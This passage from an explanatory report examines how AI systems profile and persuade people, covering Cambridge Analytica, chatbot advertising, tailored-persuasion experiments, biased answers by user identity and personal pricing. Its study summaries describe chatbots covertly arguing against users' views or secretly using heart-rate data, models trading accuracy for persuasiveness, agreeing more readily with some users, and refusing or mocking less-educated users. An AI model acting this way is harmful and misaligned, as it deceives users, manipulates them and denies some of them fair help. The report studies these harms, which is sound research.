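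The method resembled the study of Facebook likes by Kosinski and colleagues. Quiz takers' answers trained an algorithm that could then score their friends from likes alone, though the friends had not installed anything. Byte Back's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica for Deceiving Facebook Users* (2019) reports the FTC's figures of 250,000–270,000 app users and another 50–65 million people, so each quiz taker exposed roughly 200 others. MediaPost's *Cambridge Analytica Duped Facebook Users, FTC Finds* reports Facebook's own figure of up to 87 million.

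In December 2019 the FTC ruled unanimously that Cambridge Analytica had deceived these users. The app had promised not to download names or other identifying information, but it downloaded them anyway. According to Hunton's *FTC Issues Final Order in Cambridge Analytica Case*, the charges also covered a deceptive claim to be part of Privacy Shield, a scheme for transferring personal data from the EU to the US. The FTC ordered the company, by then bankrupt, to delete the data and anything developed from it. Facebook separately agreed to pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had violated an earlier privacy order.

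These rulings concern how the companies handled data. They would have been the same if the personality scores had been worthless.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), looked more closely at the methods in an inquiry that its *Investigation into data analytics for political purposes update* traces to 2017 allegations about the targeting of political adverts during the referendum on leaving the EU. The ICO (2020) reported its final conclusions in a letter to Parliament. IT Pro's *Cambridge Analytica models were exaggerated and ineffective, ICO claims* reports that the regulator thought Cambridge Analytica had exaggerated what its models could do. The regulator also thought the models were probably inaccurate, and in particular likely to do much worse on new people than on the people whose data had trained them.

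The letter also called the company's methods "in the main, well recognised processes using commonly available technology", as quoted in International Institute of Communications' *No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data* (2020). That headline is too generous, because the FTC found that the company had obtained its data by deception. In the passage quoted by City AM's *Cambridge Analytica did not misuse data to influence Brexit, watchdog rules*, the Information Commissioner wrote that the company had not been involved in the referendum campaign, which is a separate question from how it obtained its data.

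In the United States, Ted Cruz's presidential campaign paid the company $5.8 million, and he lost the Republican nomination to Donald Trump, whose campaign later hired the company and won. Neither result shows whether the targeting worked, because each campaign did many other things at the same time. To measure the effect, someone would have had to withhold the targeted messages from a comparable group of voters, and no such test is publicly known. The claim that the company swung elections is based mainly on its own marketing and the accounts of former employees.

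### Facebook and insecure teenagers

Personality is fairly stable, but advertisers can also time a message to a passing mood. In May 2017 the newspaper *The Australian* reported on a confidential document that Facebook executives had prepared for a large bank. It said the document described how Facebook could tell from posts and photos when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless", and when they needed "a confidence boost".

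Facebook called the report misleading. It said that it offered no tools for targeting people by their emotional state, that a researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that the data were anonymous and aggregated. It also admitted that the research had not gone through its usual review. In 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had shared such information with advertisers. Meta, Facebook's parent company, called the testimony false.

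The public record doesn't settle who is right about the advertisers. But Facebook did not deny in its reply that it could detect these moods, at least across groups of teenagers. The lack of a tool labelled "insecure" would offer limited protection, because an algorithm that shows adverts to whoever is likely to click could learn that certain teenagers click on beauty products late at night, much as the model trained on simulated users learned to target people by their favourite colour.

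### Adverts based on chatbot conversations

Chatbot users often describe their worries in full sentences, whereas Facebook had to estimate people's worries from likes and posts. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI*, published in August 2026, reports that Meta can use people's interactions with its assistant, Meta AI, including some through its smart glasses, to personalise adverts across its services. Meta says it doesn't use conversations about certain sensitive topics, including health, politics and religion, for this purpose.

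Excluding conversations by topic removes only the most obvious evidence. A user may reveal her religion by asking for recipes for a particular festival. Meta decides whether that conversation counts as being about religion, and outsiders can't check how it classifies it.

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test adverts in ChatGPT. It said adverts would not affect the chatbot's answers, it would not sell users' data or show their conversations to advertisers, and users could turn off personalised adverts. The privacy promises would stop advertisers from reading a user's profile, but advertisers don't need to read it if OpenAI uses the conversation to choose who sees the advert. The promise about answers matters more for manipulation, because users would find it much harder to recognise a sales pitch inside advice.

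Axios quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, who expects that without strong privacy protections "the incentive to monetize that knowledge will be hard to resist". This is a reasonable prediction about companies' behaviour, but it does not establish how much more persuasive the knowledge makes an advert.

### What tailoring can gain

Suppose a campaign has two messages. Message A raises support by 5 points among half of voters and by 1 point among the other half. Message B does the reverse. The campaign can send everyone the same message or use profiles to guess which message would persuade each voter more.

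| What the campaign does | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| Sends A to everyone, or B to everyone | 3 |
| Sends the better message to 60% of voters and the worse one to 40% | 3.4 |
| Sends the better message to every voter | 5 |

The middle row is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1. In general, when the two groups are of equal size:

extra gain = (share of correct guesses − 0.5) × (effect of the better message − effect of the worse one)

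Both factors can be small. If the two effects were 3.2 and 2.8 points instead of 5 and 1, even perfect targeting would gain only 3.2 points, compared with 3 for a single message. Targeting at 60% accuracy would gain 3.04. Targeting therefore helps a campaign only if people respond differently to its messages, and a profile of their personalities may contain little information about how their responses differ.

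An accuracy of 60% is also realistic for personality. If scores follow bell curves, a program with the correlations of 0.29 to 0.40 given earlier for social media data would put about 59–63% of people in the correct half of the population. The campaign would get only a fifth to a quarter of the extra gain from perfect targeting.

The benefit of targeting also depends on what the targeted messages replace. If a better writer produced a message C that raised support by 4 points among everyone, targeting with A and B would beat it only if the guesses were right more than 75% of the time. Comparing a matched message with a mismatched one also exaggerates the benefit. In the example, the matched message has five times the effect of the mismatched one, but a campaign that had been sending everybody A would increase its effect by only two thirds if it switched to perfect targeting.

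### Adverts matched to personality

The most influential evidence that psychographic targeting works comes from three Facebook advertising campaigns, which Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and colleagues described in 2017. Facebook didn't let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers selected them by pages they had liked. Earlier data had shown which pages were popular with extraverts and which with introverts.

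The largest campaign advertised a beauty retailer to women in the UK. One advert for extraverts read "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)", and one for introverts read "Beauty doesn't have to shout". Women whose advert matched the personality suggested by their likes were about 1.5 times as likely to buy something as women whose advert didn't. The second campaign matched adverts for a crossword app to people's openness to experience. The third showed introverts either a calmer advert for a puzzle game or the game's standard one. Across the three campaigns, matching raised clicks by up to 40% and purchases by up to 50%.

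The absolute numbers are small. The beauty campaign reached about 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases, or about 12 per 100,000. A 50% increase would mean roughly 15 purchases per 100,000 with matched adverts and 10 with mismatched ones. Five more sales per 100,000 people can be worthwhile for a company that reaches millions, but almost nobody who saw a matched advert bought anything. The first two campaigns compared matched adverts with mismatched ones. In the third, the calmer version got about 30% more clicks and 20% more installations than the standard advert.

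Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that the campaigns weren't properly randomised. Facebook's algorithm shows each advert to the members of the chosen audience who seem most likely to respond. The extraverts who saw the extravert advert may therefore have differed from those who saw the introvert one, which could explain some of the difference in sales.

Matz and colleagues replied that the algorithm was highly unlikely to explain their results. This is reasonable, because if it had found keener shoppers for one of the adverts, that advert should have sold more in both audiences. Instead, the better-selling advert changed with the audience. But the algorithm may find likely buyers more easily when the advert suits the audience, which would make a real effect of matching look larger than it is. The campaigns therefore provide decent evidence that matching helps,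 but not a good estimate of how much.

Language models have since made it cheap to write a different advert for every personality. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 paper by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT wrote messages matched to people's personality traits or political ideology. Participants found these messages more persuasive than non-personalised ones, and the matching also affected outcomes such as how much they were willing to pay or donate.

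### Tailoring to demographics and opinions

Most experiments with language models have used simpler facts than personality. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had people debate questions such as whether pupils should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

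The odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with these personal facts than when it was a human without them. But this comparison both replaces a person with an AI and adds the facts. The fair test of tailoring is to compare GPT-4 with the facts to GPT-4 without them.

The original paper called that difference significant (P = 0.04). In *Author Correction* (September 2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported that this was a calculation error. The facts raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, but plausible values range from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase (P = 0.07). The experiment was too small to tell a large benefit from none. Human debaters who received the same facts did no better than those who didn't, and may have done slightly worse.

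Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had enough participants to detect small effects. British adults talked with a language model about a political issue for nine minutes on average and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers tried three ways of personalising:

- They put the participant's initial rating, and her written reasons for it, into the model's instructions.
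- They trained the model on past conversations that included such opinions along with nine demographic and political facts.
- They trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies, given all of this information.

On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1. By comparison, a model with the bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points, and telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.60. This is the situation with message C, where one better approach for everyone gains more than adapting to each person. (The facts weren't always true. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.)

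Argyle (2025) likewise found no evidence that customising a political message works much better than sending everyone the same one. Another experiment, by Hackenburg and Helen Margetts, found no benefit from tailoring political messages to demographics. Jacob Teeny and Matz responded that this doesn't show that personalised persuasion fails. They argued that someone who cares little about her age or sex has no reason to be moved by a message tailored to it, and that tailoring to personality or moral values may work better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that their result might be a lower bound.

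A deviation profile can record much that a demographic label leaves out, so failures of demographic tailoring are weak evidence about what a good deviation profile could do.

### What a wrong profile costs

In the example with two messages, voters who got the wrong one moved by 1 point instead of 3. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested whether real people also respond less to a mismatched message. Participants read a short appeal from each of six cancer charities, then divided a bonus of ten cents between themselves and the charities. Some appeals were generic, some suited the participant's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and some suited a person who differed on all four. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would see an appeal meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. People wrote some of the appeals, and GPT-4.5 wrote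 the others.

In the first experiment, well-matched appeals raised no more than generic ones, and mismatched appeals raised less. In the second, well-matched appeals received 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic ones, a gain of about a quarter of a cent per appeal. Mismatched appeals received 11.0%, about the same as generic ones.

Participants in both experiments rated GPT-4.5's mismatched appeals as less persuasive than its generic ones. But a profile that gets all four facts wrong is an extreme case. A real profile would more often get one fact wrong and the others right, which would probably reduce persuasiveness less.

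These results give companies some reason to avoid careless targeting. They also suggest that people whose profiles are wrong may be slightly harder to persuade, which is a small advantage for unusual people whom a system misjudges.

### Personal background, long histories and heart rate

Chatbots often adapt an explanation to the user's job or hobbies. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, tested this with a scenario in which an invented city had to set a budget for the risks of a flood barrier. Participants first read the experts' recommendation and then talked with an assistant that argued against it. The arguments were the same for everyone, but some participants got them with analogies from their own work, studies or hobbies, and some with praise and emojis.

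The plain, neutral assistant was the most persuasive. Adding either the participant's background or warmth made confidence in the experts fall by about 7 fewer points on a 100-point scale. Adding both made the assistant about as persuasive as the plain version. Participants' decisions hardly differed between the versions. In each group, more than half of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

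The personalisation was unsubtle, since the assistant announced that it would explain things based on the participant's background. That may have made people suspicious. Yazan and colleagues also suggest that the analogies diluted the arguments, as they added about 21 words but no information about the budget.

Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used much richer information. Their participants discussed personal relationships with a chatbot for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had a description of each participant, based on a long survey of their psychology, life events and hobbies. A second group's had summaries of each participant's earlier conversations, and a third group's had neither. Participants noticed the personalisation, but it didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of the impossible suggestions it made in a final task.

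People whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations did accept more of its plausible suggestions, and the amount they revealed about themselves grew faster from day to day. Both findings come from exploratory analyses, so they may be due to chance. If the second is real, memory helps a company collect material for a profile even when it doesn't make the chatbot more influential. In this study, though, the chatbot was giving advice and wasn't trying to change anyone's mind.

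A person's posting history can also help predict which arguments will persuade them. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their mind. For each new post, the system searches the writer's old posts for relevant material, such as views on individual freedom if the subject is healthcare, and summarises it in a short profile. A language model then uses the profile to predict whether a given reply will change the writer's mind.

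With Llama 3.3, the profile raised the F1 score from 0.33 to 0.47. This overstates the improvement, because F1 depends partly on how readily the model predicts success. Given one successful and one unsuccessful reply, the model would rank them correctly about 68% of the time with the profile and 65% without it. With GPT-4o mini, the profile made the ranking slightly worse. The system only predicted reactions to replies that other people had already written, so these results don't show whether a chatbot could use such a profile to write more persuasive replies.

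Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, report a much larger effect from information that people never chose to give. Participants wore a virtual reality headset and argued with a chatbot about their own opinions. In some conversations the chatbot secretly received their heart rate and pupil size, along with each person's resting values, which served as the norm. It also had instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone.

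Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the adaptive chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a 7-point scale than the version without it. After the researchers disclosed the sensing, the difference shrank to 0.33 points, but the disclosure always came halfway through the session, so its timing may explain the drop. One participant said he knew about the signals but couldn't tell what the chatbot was doing with them. Over the whole study, opinions moved toward the chatbot's side in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without it.

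The study had only 24 participants, and the adaptive chatbot received different instructions as well as different data. It asked fewer questions and made more statements, which could be why people found it persuasive. A chatbot given the same instructions and another person's heart rate might have done as well. Without that comparison, the result justifies a larger experiment but provides little evidence that physiological data makes a chatbot more persuasive.

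### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Most of the experiments with language models showed a persuasive message to people who had agreed to read or discuss it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot and had American voters spend four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

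At the end of the study, some of the people with an unmodified chatbot had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points toward the side the chatbot argued for. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support by 1 point, with a plausible range from −1.6 to 3.7. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was just distinguishable from zero and about a tenth as large as the open one.

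The covert chatbot had few opportunities to raise basic income and did so in only about 3.4% of conversations. 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. When the chatbot raised it, it wrote a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Timing explains part of the gap in effect, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. But among people who had a conversation with an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was less than a third of the open one.

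Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it, so a company that tried this might lose customers. That is somewhat reassuring about covert political persuasion, but less so about advertising, because a company that places adverts beside a chatbot's answers doesn't have to wait for a natural opening in the conversation.

The experiment also does not show whether a profile makes the chatbot more persuasive, because the researchers did not vary how much it knew about each person beyond her existing opinion, which it used to decide which side to argue. Basic income may also be a poor subject for detecting an effect of profiling. Velez and colleagues cite an earlier study in which random and targeted messages both changed opinions about basic income, while only targeted messages clearly changed opinions about an immigration policy.

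### What the experiments leave untested

The table shows what each experiment's tailoring used and how much difference it made.

| Study | What the system used | People | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, 2017 | Personality, estimated from likes | Over 3.5 million | Mismatched or standard adverts | Up to 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases |
| Salvi and colleagues, as corrected | Six demographic and political facts | 900 | GPT-4 without the facts | 48.7% higher odds, not significant |
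| Hackenburg and colleagues | Prior opinion, demographics, politics | 76,977 | Models without the information | 0.43 points out of 100 |
| Caffier and colleagues, first experiment | Age, sex, politics, religiosity | 658 | Generic appeals | No significant gain |
| Caffier and colleagues, second experiment | Age, sex, politics, religiosity | 642 | Generic appeals | 13.7% of the bonus instead of 11.1% |
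| Yazan and colleagues | Work, studies or hobbies | 407 | Neutral assistant without them | About 7 points less persuasive |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Long survey or earlier conversations | 992 | Chatbot without them | Mostly none, for advice |
| Wei and colleagues | Heart rate and pupil size | 24 | Chatbot without them | Rated 1.42 points higher out of 7 |
| Velez and colleagues | Prior opinion, to choose a side | 3,160 | Unmodified chatbot | 1 point covertly, 21 openly |

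The largest experiment with language models found that using people's demographics and prior opinions made the models slightly more persuasive. There is stronger evidence for targeting by personality, but the field studies have the randomisation problem that Eckles and colleagues identified. None of these experiments tested whether a chatbot told to persuade someone does better with a detailed personal history than without one. A company with a memory feature and an advertising business could test this on its own users, but it would have little reason to publish an embarrassing result.

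The experiments also provide little evidence about exploiting people's weaknesses, because most of them concerned political opinions, small donations or hypothetical decisions. Ethics boards would be unlikely to approve an experiment that offered loans to impulsive people late at night, so the most worrying uses are among the hardest to study.

An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. A gain of 0.43 points could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that 2% of people moved by 21.5 points and the rest not at all. In the training experiment with simulated users, 2% was also the share of susceptible people, and the model learned to find them. A political campaign cares about the average, but a susceptible person can learn almost nothing from it about her own risk.

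## Discrimination against people who differ

A company may use a person's profile to decide whether she gets a job, what advice she receives or how much she pays. These decisions can harm her even if the company never tries to persuade her of anything.

An employer's software might reject a job applicant because she is disabled, or because she took a long time to complete the application form, which is more common among disabled people. Even if she has no disability, the software might reject her because she behaves differently from most applicants.

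In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and other laws cover age and disability. Rejecting a job applicant because of one of these traits is therefore usually illegal.

Slowness with a form is a *proxy*, a feature that stands in for a trait because the two are correlated. Rejecting people by a proxy can also be illegal, even if nobody meant to discriminate. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, describe how such cases work under Title VII. The applicant first has to show that a practice hurts a protected group more than other people. The employer can reply that the business needs the practice, and the applicant can still win by pointing to an alternative that would meet that need with less harm. (In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies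 to give such cases low priority, but private individuals can still sue.)

Most discrimination law protects only listed traits, and being unlike other people isn't one of them. An applicant who is merely slow therefore has no claim under it.

### Why deleting a trait leaves its proxies

An employer that wants to avoid discriminating might delete a protected trait, such as disability, from every profile. Suppose 1,000 people applied to this employer in the past, 100 of them disabled. Its managers rejected every disabled applicant and accepted 90% of the others. The managers never looked at how long anyone took to fill in the application form.

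| | Disabled | Not disabled | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow with the form | 60 | 90 | 81 of 150 (54%) |
| Not slow | 40 | 810 | 729 of 850 (86%) |

The employer now deletes the disability column and trains a program to imitate the managers. Speed never influenced the managers' decisions, but they accepted 54% of slow applicants and 86% of the rest, so the program learns to score slow applicants lower. If it rejects every slow applicant, it turns away 60% of disabled applicants and 10% of the others. It also turns away 81 people without a disability whom the managers had accepted.

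Deleting the speed column as well would not be enough if other entries in the profile were correlated with disability, and a deviation profile consists largely of such entries. It may also record that an applicant turned on captions, enlarged the text or asked for a phone call instead of a video interview. Some of these entries may be relevant to the job, as speed would be for someone who dispatches ambulances, so deleting them all could remove information the employer needs. Without the disability column, the employer also can't calculate the 60% and 10% figures that would reveal the problem.

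### Answers that depend on who seems to be asking

Language models pick up proxies for a user's demographic group from ordinary conversation. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested three small open models (Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2) on 14,000 simulated conversations. In each, a user asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits over six rounds. Some topics were neutral, and others were stereotypically associated with a particular group, such as miso soup with Asian people. The researchers trained a classifier to read the model's assumptions about the user from its activations.

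When the user had not mentioned race, Gemma inferred that the user was Asian, according to the classifier, in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian topics and 7.4% of those without stereotypes. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and 0%.

Users could not always correct a model's inferences about them by saying who they were. When they stated their gender and then discussed topics associated with another gender, Llama assigned them the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations. When asked "What is my race?", the models hardly ever named the group that the user's topics suggested. But when a user who had discussed stereotypically Asian topics asked for a story about a festival from "my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

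Real conversations contain fewer clichés than these did, and the study didn't measure whether anyone got worse advice. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) came closer in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*. They added the same final questions to 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots. The questions asked whether a symptom called for a doctor, what legal rights the user had, whether she qualified for a government benefit, what was true about a politically charged topic, and what starting salary she should get. The answers should not have depended on the user's identity, and a doctor had checked that this was true of the medical questions.

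Llama 3 gave Black and white users significantly different answers to nearly half of the medical questions it was asked. Both Llama 3 and Qwen3 were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for benefits. The models were also less likely to tell older people than younger people to see a doctor about the same symptom, and they suggested lower salaries for older people.

With thousands of conversations, even a tiny difference is statistically significant, so "nearly half" sounds worse than it is. The largest average salary gap between the main gender and ethnic groups was just over $400. For the yes-or-no questions, the average differences between these groups were roughly 0.1 or less in log odds, and a difference of 0.1 would move a 50% chance of a "yes" to about 52.5%. The study also selected the medical and legal questions that each model was least sure about. Even so, if a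 million women asked about a benefit, a drop of one percentage point in the chance of a "yes" would wrongly discourage 10,000 of them.

Both models tended to advise users from most non-white groups to see a doctor more often than white users, which could mean better care or needless worry. Race may not be the cause of this difference, because nearly all the Black participants came from Africa, and people from different groups may have talked about different things.

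How a model learns about its user also affects how much bias a study finds. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of signalling a user's age, gender or ethnicity to seven models. Of 24 comparisons between groups, 1 showed a significant difference when the model's instructions contained a name typical of the group, compared with 20 when the user stated the trait. Studies in which users state their identity may therefore overstate the bias in ordinary use, where people seldom do this. But a memory feature could make ordinary use more like those studies, because it can turn a hint in someone's writing into a saved note that explicitly states the trait and is given to the model in every later conversation.

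Some of the largest differences come from studies that describe the user in the prompt. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 were less accurate on questions about common misconceptions when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of questions from users described as both, compared with 3.6% with no biography. About 44% of its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking, and some imitated broken English. These models are now old, and the biographies that language models wrote were partly caricatures.

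*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect in Llama 3.3. The model's accuracy on questions about misconceptions varied by up to 3.8 percentage points across 18 stated user identities. A classifier could use the model's activations to tell true answers from false ones about equally well for all 18. So the model seems to have had the same information each time, but its answers changed with the user's identity.

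A model can also treat people differently by agreeing with some more readily than with others. In an exploratory analysis, *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 agreed with women's stated beliefs 19 percentage points more often than with men's. Women may have enjoyed those conversations more, but the model would have corrected fewer of their mistakes.

Full profiles can change answers much more than a single trait does. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for advice with and without a ten-item user profile that included age, gender, job, health and preferences. For each question, they listed the options useful to that user. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87% of them without the profile and 34% with it.

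In a case study of one question about how to earn extra income, the omissions followed familiar stereotypes. Users aged 22 or under heard more about online surveys and small digital tasks. Women heard more about selling crafts and freelance photography, and less about better-paid work. Users in poor physical health heard less about consulting, although many people can do it from bed. With 42 options and many traits, some of these differences are probably due to chance. Others may be reasonable, since few teenagers have the experience to work as consultants.

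### Service or stereotype?

Giving everyone the same answer would not be fair either. A pregnant woman who asks about painkillers needs different advice from most people. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) reports that graders who knew nothing about the user rated chatbots' health and financial advice as safe, at 5 out of 7. When they learned that the user was highly vulnerable, their ratings fell to 3.

An AI system can offer someone appropriate help and stereotype them in the same reply. Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAIssionate Other*, took real posts about suicidal thoughts and added a sentence such as "I'm an immigrant" or "I'm White" at the start. Six models recognised the danger and offered crisis lines at nearly the same rate whichever group the writer belonged to. But some of them explained the writer's distress differently depending on the group. Gemini 3.8 Flash blamed it on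 the writer's identity in 4.6% of replies to marginalised groups and 0.5% of replies to majority groups. In a second set of posts, the figures were 8.7% and 0.3%.

Immigrants fared worst. Gemini attributed their problems to their immigration status in 14% of replies to one set of posts and 34% of replies to the other. In one example, the reply to someone worried about rent mentioned financial worries when the post included "I'm White", but the same sentence of the reply mentioned immigration status instead when the post included "I'm an immigrant".

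Someone who opens a desperate message with "I'm an immigrant" may seem to be implying that it matters, but the models rarely made the same assumption about writers who opened with "I'm a teacher" or "I'm White". They also gave lesbian, gay, bisexual and trans writers the number of a specialised helpline in 15–28% of replies, which is helpful, but gave immigrants specialised help in fewer than 3%.

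One way to separate the two is to ask whether the trait changes the correct answer. Pregnancy changes which painkillers are safe, but being a woman doesn't change which side jobs pay well. Zhang and colleagues built a system that removes any stated trait the answer doesn't depend on, answers the question, and then optionally adapts the style to the user without changing the content. Removing the irrelevant traits cut the variation between identities by 77% on average. But changes in style can also be harmful, as Claude's mock broken English was.

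It also matters whether the user stated the trait or the model guessed it. A guess can be helpful when a mistake would do little harm. Someone who writes "colour" and asks about football probably means soccer, and can easily correct the model if not. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) treats tailoring to a guessed background as appropriate in some cases and not in others. Neplenbroek and colleagues argue that such tailoring should never rest on stereotypes alone, and that users should know what a model has inferred about them and control how it uses those inferences.

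When a model can't tell whether a trait is relevant, it can ask the user. Goel and colleagues recommend this for conversations about distress. They also tried detailed instructions written with a clinician, which reduced unsupported explanations to less than 1% of replies. But the models then said less about identity of any kind, so they probably also left out some useful discussion of it.

### Personal prices

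A shop that can estimate how much each customer would pay can charge each one a different price. Whether a customer gains or loses from this depends on the price the shop would otherwise have charged everyone.

| What the good is worth to them | Best single price | Revenue | Personal prices | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 12 | 12 | 24 | 20 and 12 | 32 |
| 20 and 8 | 20 | 20 | 20 and 8 | 28 |

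In the first case, the shop earns more by charging everyone 12 than by charging 20, which only one person would pay. The buyer who values the good at 20 therefore gets it for 12 and gains 8. With personal prices, the shop gets that 8 instead, and there are no new buyers.

In the second case, selling to both buyers at 8 would bring in only 16, so the shop charges 20 and the other buyer goes without. Personal prices let her buy at 8, but that is what the good is worth to her, so she is no better off unless the shop underestimates what she would pay and charges, say, 7. The buyer who values the good at 20 pays 20 either way.

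With more buyers, the single price depends mostly on what the majority will pay. Suppose 90 people value the good at 20 and the other 10 value it at 12. The shop would charge 20, because that brings in 1,800 and a price of 12 brings in only 1,200. The ten unusual people would be priced out, and personal prices would let them buy. If the 90 instead value the good at 12 and the 10 value it at 20, the best single price is 12, and personal prices would make each of the ten pay 8 more.

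Personal pricing tends to help unusual people who would pay less than the majority, and to hurt those who need something more than the majority does. The people it hurts could include those who aren't rich but need home delivery because a disability keeps them from getting to a shop. Competition limits the harm, because a seller can't charge anyone 20 if a rival openly sells the same thing for 12.

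In a pricing field experiment with ZipRecruiter, a website that charges employers to advertise jobs, the economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra found that personalized prices raised expected profit by 19% compared with the best single price. Customers were worse off in total, although more than 60% of them benefited.

In January 2025 the FTC published early findings from a study of "surveillance pricing", its term for using personal data to set individual prices, but they didn't establish how many shops do this. The FTC had ordered eight companies, including Mastercard and McKinsey, to hand over information about the pricing tools and advice they sell. The companies had at least 250 clients, and their tools could use a shopper's location, browsing history, mouse movements and abandoned shopping baskets. The FTC's examples were hypothetical. In one, the software identifies a shopper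 as a new parent and shows them more expensive baby thermometers at the top of the search results.

Outside tests have found price differences between shoppers more often than evidence that personal profiles caused them. In December 2025 Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative, two American advocacy groups, described a test in which 437 volunteers looked up the same groceries on the delivery service Instacart. About three quarters of the products had more than one price, and some shoppers saw prices up to 23% higher than others. Instacart said it varied prices at random and did not use personal data. It ended its price experiments later that month.

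An older case shows how pricing can discriminate through a proxy. In 2015 the news organisation ProPublica found that The Princeton Review, a tutoring company, charged between $6,600 and $8,400 for the same online course, depending on the customer's postcode. Asian customers were almost twice as likely as others to get a higher price. The company said it set prices by region and any such effect was incidental. Title VII would not have helped these customers because it covers only employment. The federal ban on racial discrimination in contracts requires proof of intent.

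Some newer laws deal with personal pricing directly, mostly by requiring sellers to disclose it. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect in November 2025, after a federal judge rejected a challenge from a retailers' association. It requires many sellers to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". Since 2022, EU rules have required online sellers to tell buyers when automated decision-making has personalised a price, but not to explain how. In 2025, legislators in California, Colorado and other states introduced bills that would ban some forms of personal pricing.

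A customer can learn from a notice that her price is personal, but not whether it is a good one. A buyer who pays 20 instead of 12 would see the same notice as a buyer who pays 8 instead of going without. The customer would have to see what other people pay to know which of these buyers she is.

### People far from the norm

Disability scholars have long studied what happens when designers build for the typical user. Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre in Toronto, once tested self-driving car software on a simulated scene of a friend crossing a road. The friend uses her feet to push her wheelchair backwards. The software drove the car into her. The developers replied that it needed to learn more about people in wheelchairs. After training on more examples, it drove into her with greater confidence, presumably because it had learned that wheelchairs usually go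 the other way.

More data made the software better at handling the typical wheelchair user but didn't help an untypical one. Treviranus pictures people's needs as a starburst, with most people packed into the middle and the rest scattered around the edge. People at the edge are far from one another as well as from the middle, so data about one of them may do little to improve how a system handles another. For example, a blind person and a person with a tremor both differ from the typical user of a website, but they need different things from it.

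Meredith Whittaker and colleagues apply a similar argument to AI in *Disability, Bias, and AI* (2019), a report from the AI Now Institute. They doubt that developers can solve the problem simply by adding disabled people to their data, because disability takes so many forms and changes over a person's life. They also ask who decides what counts as normal. For example, software that scores video job interviews by comparing candidates with a company's successful employees may mark down someone whose speech or facial expressions are unusual, even if she would do the job well.

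The same problem affects people without disabilities. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) tested language models that answered survey questions in place of particular people. The models did about equally well for men and women and for different age groups, but much worse for people whose answers were rare. This is partly inevitable, because a model that always gave the most common answer would also do badly for them. But a company that checked its system only by gender and age would conclude that it works equally well for everyone.

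### The right to be an exception

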